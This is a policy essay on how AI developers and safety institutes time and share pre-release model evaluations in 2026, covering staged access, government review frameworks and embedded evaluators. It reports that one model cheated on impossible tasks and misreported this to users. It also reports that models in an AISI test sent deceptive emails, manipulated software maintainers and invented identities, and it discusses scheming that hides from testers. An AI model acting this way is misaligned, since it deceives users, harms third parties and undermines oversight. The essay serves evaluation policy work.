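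A hosted first stage avoids this problem only if the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server before it published the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which also notes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

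### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would share a model called Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders and had no plans for a general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage and promised a public report within 90 days.

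AISI published its findings six days later, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, poorly defended networks once it had access. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

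AISI then had time to test again. In mid-May, while the public still had no access, it reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to do. The second round also showed how quickly results can go out of date when a developer keeps improving a model during a stage.

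Anthropic had already decided to limit access, and no public evidence suggests that AISI's findings changed the company's timetable. The findings were probably more useful as a warning to everyone else. AISI used them to urge organisations to install security updates and tighten their access controls before more models of this kind arrived.

On June 2 Anthropic said it would admit about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, once each had met its security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it also said that before a general release it needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking skills. To its knowledge, no developer had yet built them.

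One week later Anthropic put Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, on general release. This does not necessarily contradict the company's June 2 position. Fable 5 passed many questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). That safeguard is cruder than one that can tell a defender from an attacker, and on June 2 Anthropic may have meant only the more discerning kind. But the company had published no threshold, so outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 met the condition.

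Nine weeks, or about 45 business days, passed between the announcement and Fable 5's release, more than twice the 20 business days that the EU's code suggests. But evaluators spent that time on earlier versions, so they still had to test Fable 5 itself.

### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6 Sol

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, only around 20 companies could use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the government had asked for the limit and that the company had told officials who was taking part. OpenAI was already adding partners in other countries when it announced the public launch, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. It released the model generally on July 9.

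CAISI tested the model during those 13 days. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

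OpenAI published a system card at each stage, and their differences give some idea of what the delay achieved. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has no section on AISI's tests of the model's safeguards or its tests for sabotage. The July card has both, along with a section on the four private firms that tried to break the safeguards. It also describes a more conservative approach to hacking requests, with safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI doesn't attribute this approach to anything the government found.

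The July card also reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated on impossible tasks and played this down in its messages to the user, although it called the behaviour cheating in its private reasoning. Monitoring systems that had access only to the model's actions were much less reliable than ones that had access to its reasoning. These findings would matter to any business using the model. Ordinary customers could read them on the day they got the model, but the first 20 companies could not have learned them from the June card.

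Some of this work began well before the preview, because the four private firms had access from June 3. That gave them 17 business days before the first customers got the model and 26 before the public did, ignoring public holidays. The preview therefore extended their time beyond the 20-day yardstick. OpenAI had not wanted a staggered launch, so without the government's request the public would probably have had the model on June 26.

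Other questions were still open on July 9. METR had been unable to give a robust estimate of the model's abilities in June, and the July card repeats that result unchanged. SecureBio tested the biology safeguards after the limited release, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. OpenAI's own figures for its biology safeguards are identical in the two cards, so they don't show that it closed this gap before launch, though it may have made changes that the figures don't capture.

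### Did OpenAI need approval?

The government and the press gave very different accounts of the government's role during the 13 days. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials had approved each partner by name. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) gave OpenAI's description of a less formal process, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback. When Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for the wider launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

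The official was legally right, because the June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI appears to have treated the government's agreement as necessary. According to Quartz, Altman said that the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director had been involved, and that federal reviewers had raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He had also told employees that a government-curated access list was not sustainable in the long term.

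The disagreement also affects who has to explain the decision. An official who approves a release can reasonably be asked what evidence was sufficient. If nobody approved GPT-5.6, no official has to answer that question, and OpenAI can point out that it resolved any issues the reviewers raised.

### Early customers as a constituency

Staging should slow the entrenchment that comes from having many users. Uber's riders sent New York's City Hall 20,000 emails, which twenty companies could not do. People also have little reason to fight for a product they have never used, as Facebook found with Libra. If CAISI had found something alarming in the first week of July, OpenAI could have extended the preview without taking anything away from the public.

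The early customers are far more powerful than ordinary users, though. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies already have lobbyists and access to senior officials. Many also have good reason to keep the model because they use it to repair their own systems. In June, selected defenders got Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable 5.

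Users can also become attached to a model before a formal preview begins. On the day GPT-5.6 went on general release, the head of one software company wrote that he had been testing it for months. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that he "quickly started to go insane" after losing access. These two posts are very weak evidence of political support, but they show that OpenAI had let outsiders use the model well before June 26. A rule that counts time back from the "first" customers would need to specify whether those customers include such testers.

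Early customers sometimes report problems even when doing so hurts the developer. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and a warning from Amazon led to the suspension of Fable 5. Large customers have their own reputations and networks to protect, and their staff can find a flaw and recognise that it is serious. An ordinary user who likes a chatbot is much less likely to report a flaw in it.

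Partners' interests may also differ from the public's over how long a stage should last. A bank benefits from a long first stage if its competitors have to use a worse model. There is no public evidence that any partner has lobbied to keep others out, but early access is clearly valuable. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the government's trusted-partner programme one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". Temporary access can also become permanent. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a new programme, though other security teams can now also apply to that programme.

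### Who counts as a trusted partner?

Anthropic explained roughly how it chose its partners. Those it added in June maintained software that an attacker could exploit with catastrophic results, and for most of them it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible test for a programme meant to protect critical systems, but Anthropic applied it privately and outsiders could not check the estimates.

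The government has published no equivalent. In mid-July, the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials taking over the companies' decisions about who gets early access. The White House again denied that it approves releases. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration's framework for testing models was still secret in September, and that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview officials gave to selected companies. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the government to publish the framework.

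Without public criteria, a company that officials deny access can't tell whether it failed a security requirement, does work that officials consider unimportant, or is disliked by someone in the White House. Large companies can ask officials they already know, but a volunteer who maintains software used in thousands of hospitals probably can't, even though an attack on that software might do more harm than one on a large retailer.

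The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that NIST consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for which models the framework covers and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, provide an outside check. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI developers for money.

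Publishing the criteria would show applicants what they have to demonstrate, and it would have little downside. Officials could still keep partners' names secret so that attackers don't learn whom to target. Function-based criteria would make it easier for a small organisation with important software to argue that it qualifies, though it might still need help to meet the security requirements.

Even if the research centres are independent of developers, they are a weaker safeguard than they appear because the Defense Department would choose them under the proposal. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and a centre that relies on the department for contracts might hesitate to contradict it about an Anthropic model.

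In 2021 *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested something closer to a solution to this problem, a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access. The board could admit people whom neither the developer nor the government would have picked. It would also reassure evaluators that they would not lose access for publishing unflattering results. Anthropic has since suggested that an independent body combining public and private organisations might eventually take over work like Glasswing's, but no such board controls access to any of these models.

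### What defenders gain

Staged access was most useful in 2026 for giving defenders a head start. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos to find more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it.

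Anthropic reported that the model found flaws faster than people could check, disclose and repair them. A longer first stage therefore helps only if maintainers can release repairs in that time and other organisations install them.

A developer that holds back a model also can't count on its rivals to wait, and Anthropic's head start was shorter than it expected. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. But GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release three months after Glasswing began, and it completed AISI's 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, more than either version of Mythos that AISI had tested. This is only one test, and the public version of GPT-5.6 blocks many hacking requests.

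### What early customers reveal

A first stage also lets the developer see how people use the model in practice. OpenAI wanted to learn from its preview whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether customers could still do their normal work. Twenty vetted companies are a good test of whether normal work is still possible, because they will complain when the model refuses a reasonable request. But they have little reason to attack anyone, so they are a poor test of the safeguards against misuse. Developers still need professional testers to try to misuse the model, and will learn about some kinds of misuse only after general release.

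A small group also cannot reveal how millions of people will react emotionally to a model. For example, a security team using a model to search for software flaws would probably not have noticed the flattery that ChatGPT's users reported in April 2025.

These limits have to be weighed against what everyone else loses by waiting. OpenAI objected that government-controlled access "keeps the best tools" from developers, businesses and defenders who need them. If an attacker gets hold of the model, defenders outside the first group have to respond without it. The loss was small over 13 days, but it would grow if only the same few companies could use each new model for months.

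### Dates and results

The timing of GPT-5.6's release suggests that OpenAI's schedule influenced the decision at least as much as the test results did. On June 26, OpenAI expected general release "in the coming weeks" and planned two more weeks of human testing. It released the model 13 days later, although AISI was still bypassing the hacking safeguards. OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages about three months apart, although it cited evidence for each stage.

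OpenAI had some evidence for going ahead. It had worked to reproduce and fix the attacks that AISI reported. Its internal safety group had considered the safeguards in June, when OpenAI judged them sufficient for the preview, and again before OpenAI judged them sufficient for general release. But OpenAI has not published the standard it used to distinguish safeguards sufficient for a preview from those sufficient for general release.

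A developer could commit in advance to continuing the first stage until the safeguards meet a measurable standard. For example, the stage could last until skilled testers with a fixed amount of time can no longer find an attack that works across many kinds of request, or until the model refuses 90% of SecureBio's high-risk prompts. GPT-5.6 would have failed the refusal standard when SecureBio tested it. Requiring safeguards that nobody can break would be unreasonable, because Anthropic believes no developer can currently build them, and the stage might never end.

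Such a condition would make launch dates less predictable, which developers and their investors would dislike. It would also give developers a reason to choose easy tests or friendly testers, so an institute or an independent board should help set the condition before the first customer gets the model. A developer that then wanted to open the next stage without meeting the condition would at least have to explain why.

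## Who decides whether an institute gets access at all?

Notice periods and staged access help only evaluators who can get the model. In Britain and the United States, the developer decides whether to grant access, because neither country's safety institute can demand it. But a government can pressure the developer. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had tested them. AISI can therefore lose its evaluation time for political reasons, even if a developer releases its models slowly.

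### The September request

In the first week of September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, as Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week. The Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

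On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported the request from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) linked the request to the September 22 models, which would make Opus 5.5 the second Anthropic model that AISI had missed in a month.

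A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if American agencies had finished with the model first, which is possible.

The official reason is most convincing for a model like Mythos 5.1, which is good at hacking and available to few people. Each additional organisation with access makes a leak slightly more likely, and American agencies could use a head start to fix their networks. The reason is weaker for a model about to go on general release, such as Opus 5.5, because keeping it from British testers would have protected very little once the public could use it. AISI could then use the public version like any other customer, but the model's safeguards would hide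 some of what it could do.

Testing in Washington first also leaves AISI less of the evaluation window. If a developer allows ten business days and CAISI takes the first five, AISI has five left. If the developer allows only five, which is closer to the usual window, AISI gets none unless the developer postpones the release. The institutes could avoid this by testing at the same time, or together, as they did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

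The White House reversed its request in October. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for this. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that representatives of President Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

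AISI's access was disrupted for at least five weeks, since it had already missed Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report. The usual figure of 17 days covers only the time between that report and the Telegraph's. By mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri considered access restored, but they warned that the institute could no longer take it for granted. No one has established how long AISI has had to evaluate any model released since the reversal.

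### CAISI's agreements and the unpublished framework

CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It signed three in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. Its 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

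The public learns little from this testing now that CAISI has stopped publishing reports on particular AI systems.

The White House has separately written a framework for the voluntary reviews that the president ordered in June. It announced on August 3 that it had finished on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials briefed a group of companies on August 4 but did not plan to publish the framework.

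The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Officials from several agencies would review the models, and they reportedly want a version as close to launch as possible. This would reduce the problem of testing an outdated checkpoint but leave the developer less time to fix what the officials find.

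During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. If this account is right, the developer could lose research time as well as some sales, because its staff couldn't freely use the new model for research. It would then have a good reason to offer the government a few days instead of 30.

The framework should also settle which "trusted partners" get early access. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and British officials did not answer questions about it. It was therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether, with the September request, the White House was applying a rule the companies already knew or making a new decision.

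### The case for secrecy

The government has said little to justify keeping the framework private. The June order classifies the hacking test and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

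There are good reasons to keep the test and the threshold secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which abilities worried American officials. But these reasons don't apply to the rules on how to submit a model, how long officials have to reply or who may see the results. The White House could publish those rules and keep each company's submission confidential, as is done under American merger law.

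Smaller developers have two main complaints. Officials did not brief every company, so some have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. The framework also appears to leave out models with published weights, so their developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Companies that work with these models don't know whether they could submit one.

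The first complaint is hard to answer. Some smaller companies attended the August briefing, according to Forlini, but that does not help those that weren't invited. The second is more speculative, because there is no public evidence that a review leads to a certificate or a government contract. The omission also spares developers of open models some work. It creates a larger problem for the government, since the Chinese models that worry it most have published weights and would escape review.

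The critics disagree about what should replace the framework. Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime", while Americans for Responsible Innovation wants public and enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced models so that outsiders can question its decisions.

### What a developer gains and loses

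A developer will normally cooperate with an institute if the benefits of testing, including avoiding the trouble a refusal would cause, outweigh the drawbacks. For most developers, they have. AISI tests models for free, using experts who can draw on secret knowledge about weapons, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A developer can also cite the tests in its system card, and cooperating gives ministers less reason to pass a law.

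Sharing a model with an institute takes staff time, risks a leak, and could produce a result that embarrasses the company or delays a launch. In September 2026 the White House added another risk. A developer that shared a model with AISI would now be defying a government that had shut down Fable 5 three months earlier and could restore its export controls. The British government could make no comparable threat. Anthropic might have valued AISI's work as much as ever and still decided to withhold the model.

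Developers have never faced serious consequences for refusing AISI access. According to Computer Weekly, Politico had reported by 2024 that the institute could not get some of the models companies had promised at the Bletchley Park summit. The Commons science committee responded that the next government should publicly name developers that did not submit their models, UKAuthority reported in *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

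Publicly naming a company that refused access might embarrass it if it refused for its own convenience, but would have less effect if it was following a request from its own government. The press reported Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 within about a week, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. There is no sign that this publicity changed the decision.

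AISI also needs developers more than any one developer needs AISI. Without new models, it would struggle to keep its knowledge up to date or attract good staff. A developer that loses AISI can still turn to CAISI, METR or a private firm, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that competition from such groups is growing. Several of these groups, including some in the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect. This gives AISI influence over how others test but little leverage, because Inspect is open source and anyone can keep using it.

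British ministers have more to bargain with than AISI does. They can raise the matter with the White House, offer cooperation on security or threaten legislation. AISI's good relations with developers had not been enough to protect its access. If Narayan's lobbying did bring about the October reversal, a negotiation between two governments restored that access.

### Can an institute publish unwelcome results?

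AISI has published results that developers would probably have preferred to avoid. In one test, it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately gave the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

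AISI published its report on August 4. Nolan wrote that AISI had counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had sent deceptive emails, manipulated people who maintain real software and invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report also reflected badly on AISI, which had provided the internet connection. The institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default and begun building real-time monitoring.

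Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 a month later, more likely because of the American government than in retaliation. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the government to expand access to international partners. OpenAI, which the August report also embarrassed, still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra. On October 23, less than two weeks after the reversal, Anthropic published its own analysis of the incident alongside a second report from AISI.

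But outsiders cannot rule out retaliation, because a developer under a voluntary arrangement doesn't have to give a reason for refusing access. An institute's staff may also worry about losing access to the next model when they decide how bluntly to describe the current one, and outsiders cannot measure how often that happens.

A damaging result just before a launch would be a harder test of AISI's independence than the August report, which came eight weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and so could not delay its launch. Before release, a public warning could hurt the developer far more, and AISI would have a stronger incentive to settle the matter privately.

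### Would a legal right work better?

A legal right of access would make it harder for a developer to refuse. If Washington informally asked the developer not to share a model, the company could also reply that British law required it to. A developer that shares models because AISI is useful or because it fears public criticism can't give that reply.

Britain may be moving in this direction. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Smith (2026) criticises how broad this discretion would be in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The power to test platforms also may not cover unreleased models.

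Enforcement would be difficult too. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged, most of the companies building the best models are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain's main leverage over them is its market, so it could require access to a model before the developer sells it to British customers. This would suit a product like Opus 5.5, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to American organisations. The British government would have had no sale to block, although criminals could still have used a stolen copy to attack British hospitals.

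A British right of access could not overcome a formal American ban either. If the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using a new model, as it did with Fable 5, an American developer could not lawfully give the model to AISI, even if British law required it. The developer would have to stay out of the British market until the ban ended. Britain would need an agreement with the United States to prevent this.

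Forcing developers to give access might also make them less helpful. A law can require a company to provide a model, but it is harder to require its engineers to explain odd results, suggest better tests or prepare a version without safeguards at short notice. AISI has obtained much of this help through goodwill. If its findings could lead directly to a fine or a ban, developers' lawyers would probably want to review every conversation.

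Parliament could reduce this problem by keeping the legal right in reserve. AISI would continue to negotiate access as it does now, and a separate regulator could demand the model if a developer refused or offered an unreasonably short window. Like a notice rule, the law would need to specify which version the developer must provide and for how long. Separating the regulator from AISI would also let the institute's researchers keep helping developers without having to punish them.

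### What can unpublished findings do?

An unpublished finding can still make a model safer. The developer can repair a safeguard, and ministers can quietly warn banks or hospitals to install security updates. Keeping a flaw secret also helps at first, because attackers could use a detailed public account to exploit it before anyone had fixed it.

Legislators get much less from an unpublished finding. *E*, the time until someone has a result they can act on, ends for the developer when the institute sends it the results, but for a member of parliament only when the institute publishes them or briefs her in private. If neither happens, a product can become entrenched while only the developer and a few officials know about the danger.

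British MPs have had to ask for basic information. On September 4 the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan how confident the government was that developers were testing their models thoroughly enough before deployment, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons letter). In October another committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Published findings would let MPs ask about a specific failure and whether the company had fixed it.

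Confidential briefings can partly replace publishing evidence, as they did before Congress voted on TikTok. But secret evidence is less useful for defending a restriction once users and businesses object. The government never published its evidence against Fable 5, so customers and legislators could not judge whether the danger justified losing the model.

An institute could publish useful information about its testing without revealing how to attack a model. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked AISI to disclose which models it had tested, a summary of the results and whether it had requested changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. AISI could also publish the date it first received each model, and say when it had not received one. If it had done this, customers and MPs would have known on the day Mythos 5.1 was released that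 AISI had not tested it.

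## How do the mechanisms compare on the same release?

A notice period and staged access both give evaluators more time after a developer has finished a model. Evaluators can also start earlier, while the developer is still training it. This need not delay the launch, but evaluators have to test versions that may differ from the finished model, and they learn many of the developer's secrets.

### Access during training

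Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for starting evaluations during training, mainly because of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Tests of the final version can miss scheming if the model chooses carefully when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior elsewhere. An earlier checkpoint might be less careful. Suppose that halfway through training, a model begins to write openly about tricking its graders, and later training teaches it to stop writing about this. A tester who sees only the final version will find nothing, whether the model has lost the aim or learned to hide it.

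With the least access, evaluators test saved checkpoints or send the developer tests to run. With more access, they can inspect the training data and training tasks, which may show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour. They can also review the developer's decisions. If staff keep responding to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning, they may hide the problem without removing it.

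Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and it says nobody has yet seen a model scheme in this sense outside experiments. It also plans to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them.

Secrecy is the main practical obstacle. Training data is valuable mostly in bulk, so evaluators can study it on the developer's own machines, which limit how much they can copy. But a new training method may take only a few sentences to describe, so an evaluator could remember it without copying anything. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends giving evaluators only the access they need, for a limited time. It also warns against letting security concerns hinder tests that matter for safety.

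Apollo expects that these assessments won't slow releases, because they run alongside training. This seems right for the testing itself. A serious finding could still delay the launch if the developer had to retrain the model, but that delay would have a clear purpose.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said they would examine the company's training as well as its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun work. Its six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

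Anthropic can't veto the team's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions. METR had less protection when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic document (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), because Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions and METR published the review on its own site, but the reviewers had seen only the document itself.

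METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much they have to take on trust.

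The report still had some political effect. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field are calling for new regulation. An evaluator's conclusion can evidently influence debate even when most of the evidence stays private, at least if people trust the evaluator.

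Amodei compared METR's arrangement with Anthropic to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, has too few staff, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The November report is decent evidence that METR can publish things that cause trouble for Anthropic, but METR can't order Anthropic to act on them, as a bank supervisor often can with a bank.

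### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the groups that would work inside the company. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

Apollo's assignment is the longer of the two whose lengths are public. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use. They will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

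Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

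OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If it found a danger in one of these models, the committee would know, but legislators and the public would not. Transluce can say whether these restrictions affected its conclusions and which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo can also explain the limits on its work.

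Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage the people most worth hearing from. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

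Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that people should welcome the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but that it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, but the limits on publication were deliberate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

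These evaluators are all private groups, so AISI and CAISI gain time from the arrangements only if developers give them similar access or let the groups share what they find.

### Slower growth and agreed withdrawal

A developer could also launch on time but limit how many new users get the model each week. Or it could agree with an institute before launch on which findings would make it withdraw the model and return users to an older one.

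OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recommends starting with limited access and keeping the ability to pause or roll back a model. It doesn't specify how many people should have access at each step, or how serious a failure would justify a rollback. A commitment that outsiders could check would need to specify both, along with who decides whether a failure has occurred.

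An agreement on withdrawal would settle the terms before people depend on the product, as the 2022 changes to American drug law do. The developer would also have to keep the older model running, or it might face a protest like the one over GPT-4o.

### An invented release

The release below is invented to show how the mechanisms differ when everything else is the same. A developer finishes a model on day 0 and plans to launch it on day 7. A full evaluation takes 28 days. After general release, 100 million people adopt the model each week and nobody stops using it. Evaluators normally get the model on day 0 and continue testing after launch if they need to.

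If results arrive on day *D* and general release comes on day *R*, the number of users when the results arrive is:

100 million × (*D* − *R*) / 7

If the results arrive on or before the day of release, the number is zero. The table gives the number for each mechanism, then gives it again for an evaluation that takes 45 days. The staged release lasts 13 days, like the GPT-5.6 preview, and the table leaves out the few customers who get early access.

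| Mechanism | Testing starts | General release | Users when a 28-day evaluation ends | Users when a 45-day evaluation ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 | Day 7 | 300 million | 543 million |
| 30-day standstill from day 0 | Day 0 | Day 30 | None | 214 million |
| 13 days of staged access from day 7 | Day 0 | Day 20 | 114 million | 357 million |
| Access during training | Day −21 | Day 7 | None | 243 million |
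| Growth limit of 10 million users a week | Day 0 | Day 7 | 30 million | 54 million |

The table has no row for agreed withdrawal conditions because they wouldn't change any of these numbers. They would affect how easily the developer could act on the results.

The growth rate is a guess, and a developer with a popular product could move most of its existing users to a new model in a day. The number of users is also only a rough measure of entrenchment, because most people who had used a model for three weeks could go back to the previous one, as Fable 5's customers did in June. The table is a better guide to how many people a late finding would affect than to how entrenched the model would be.

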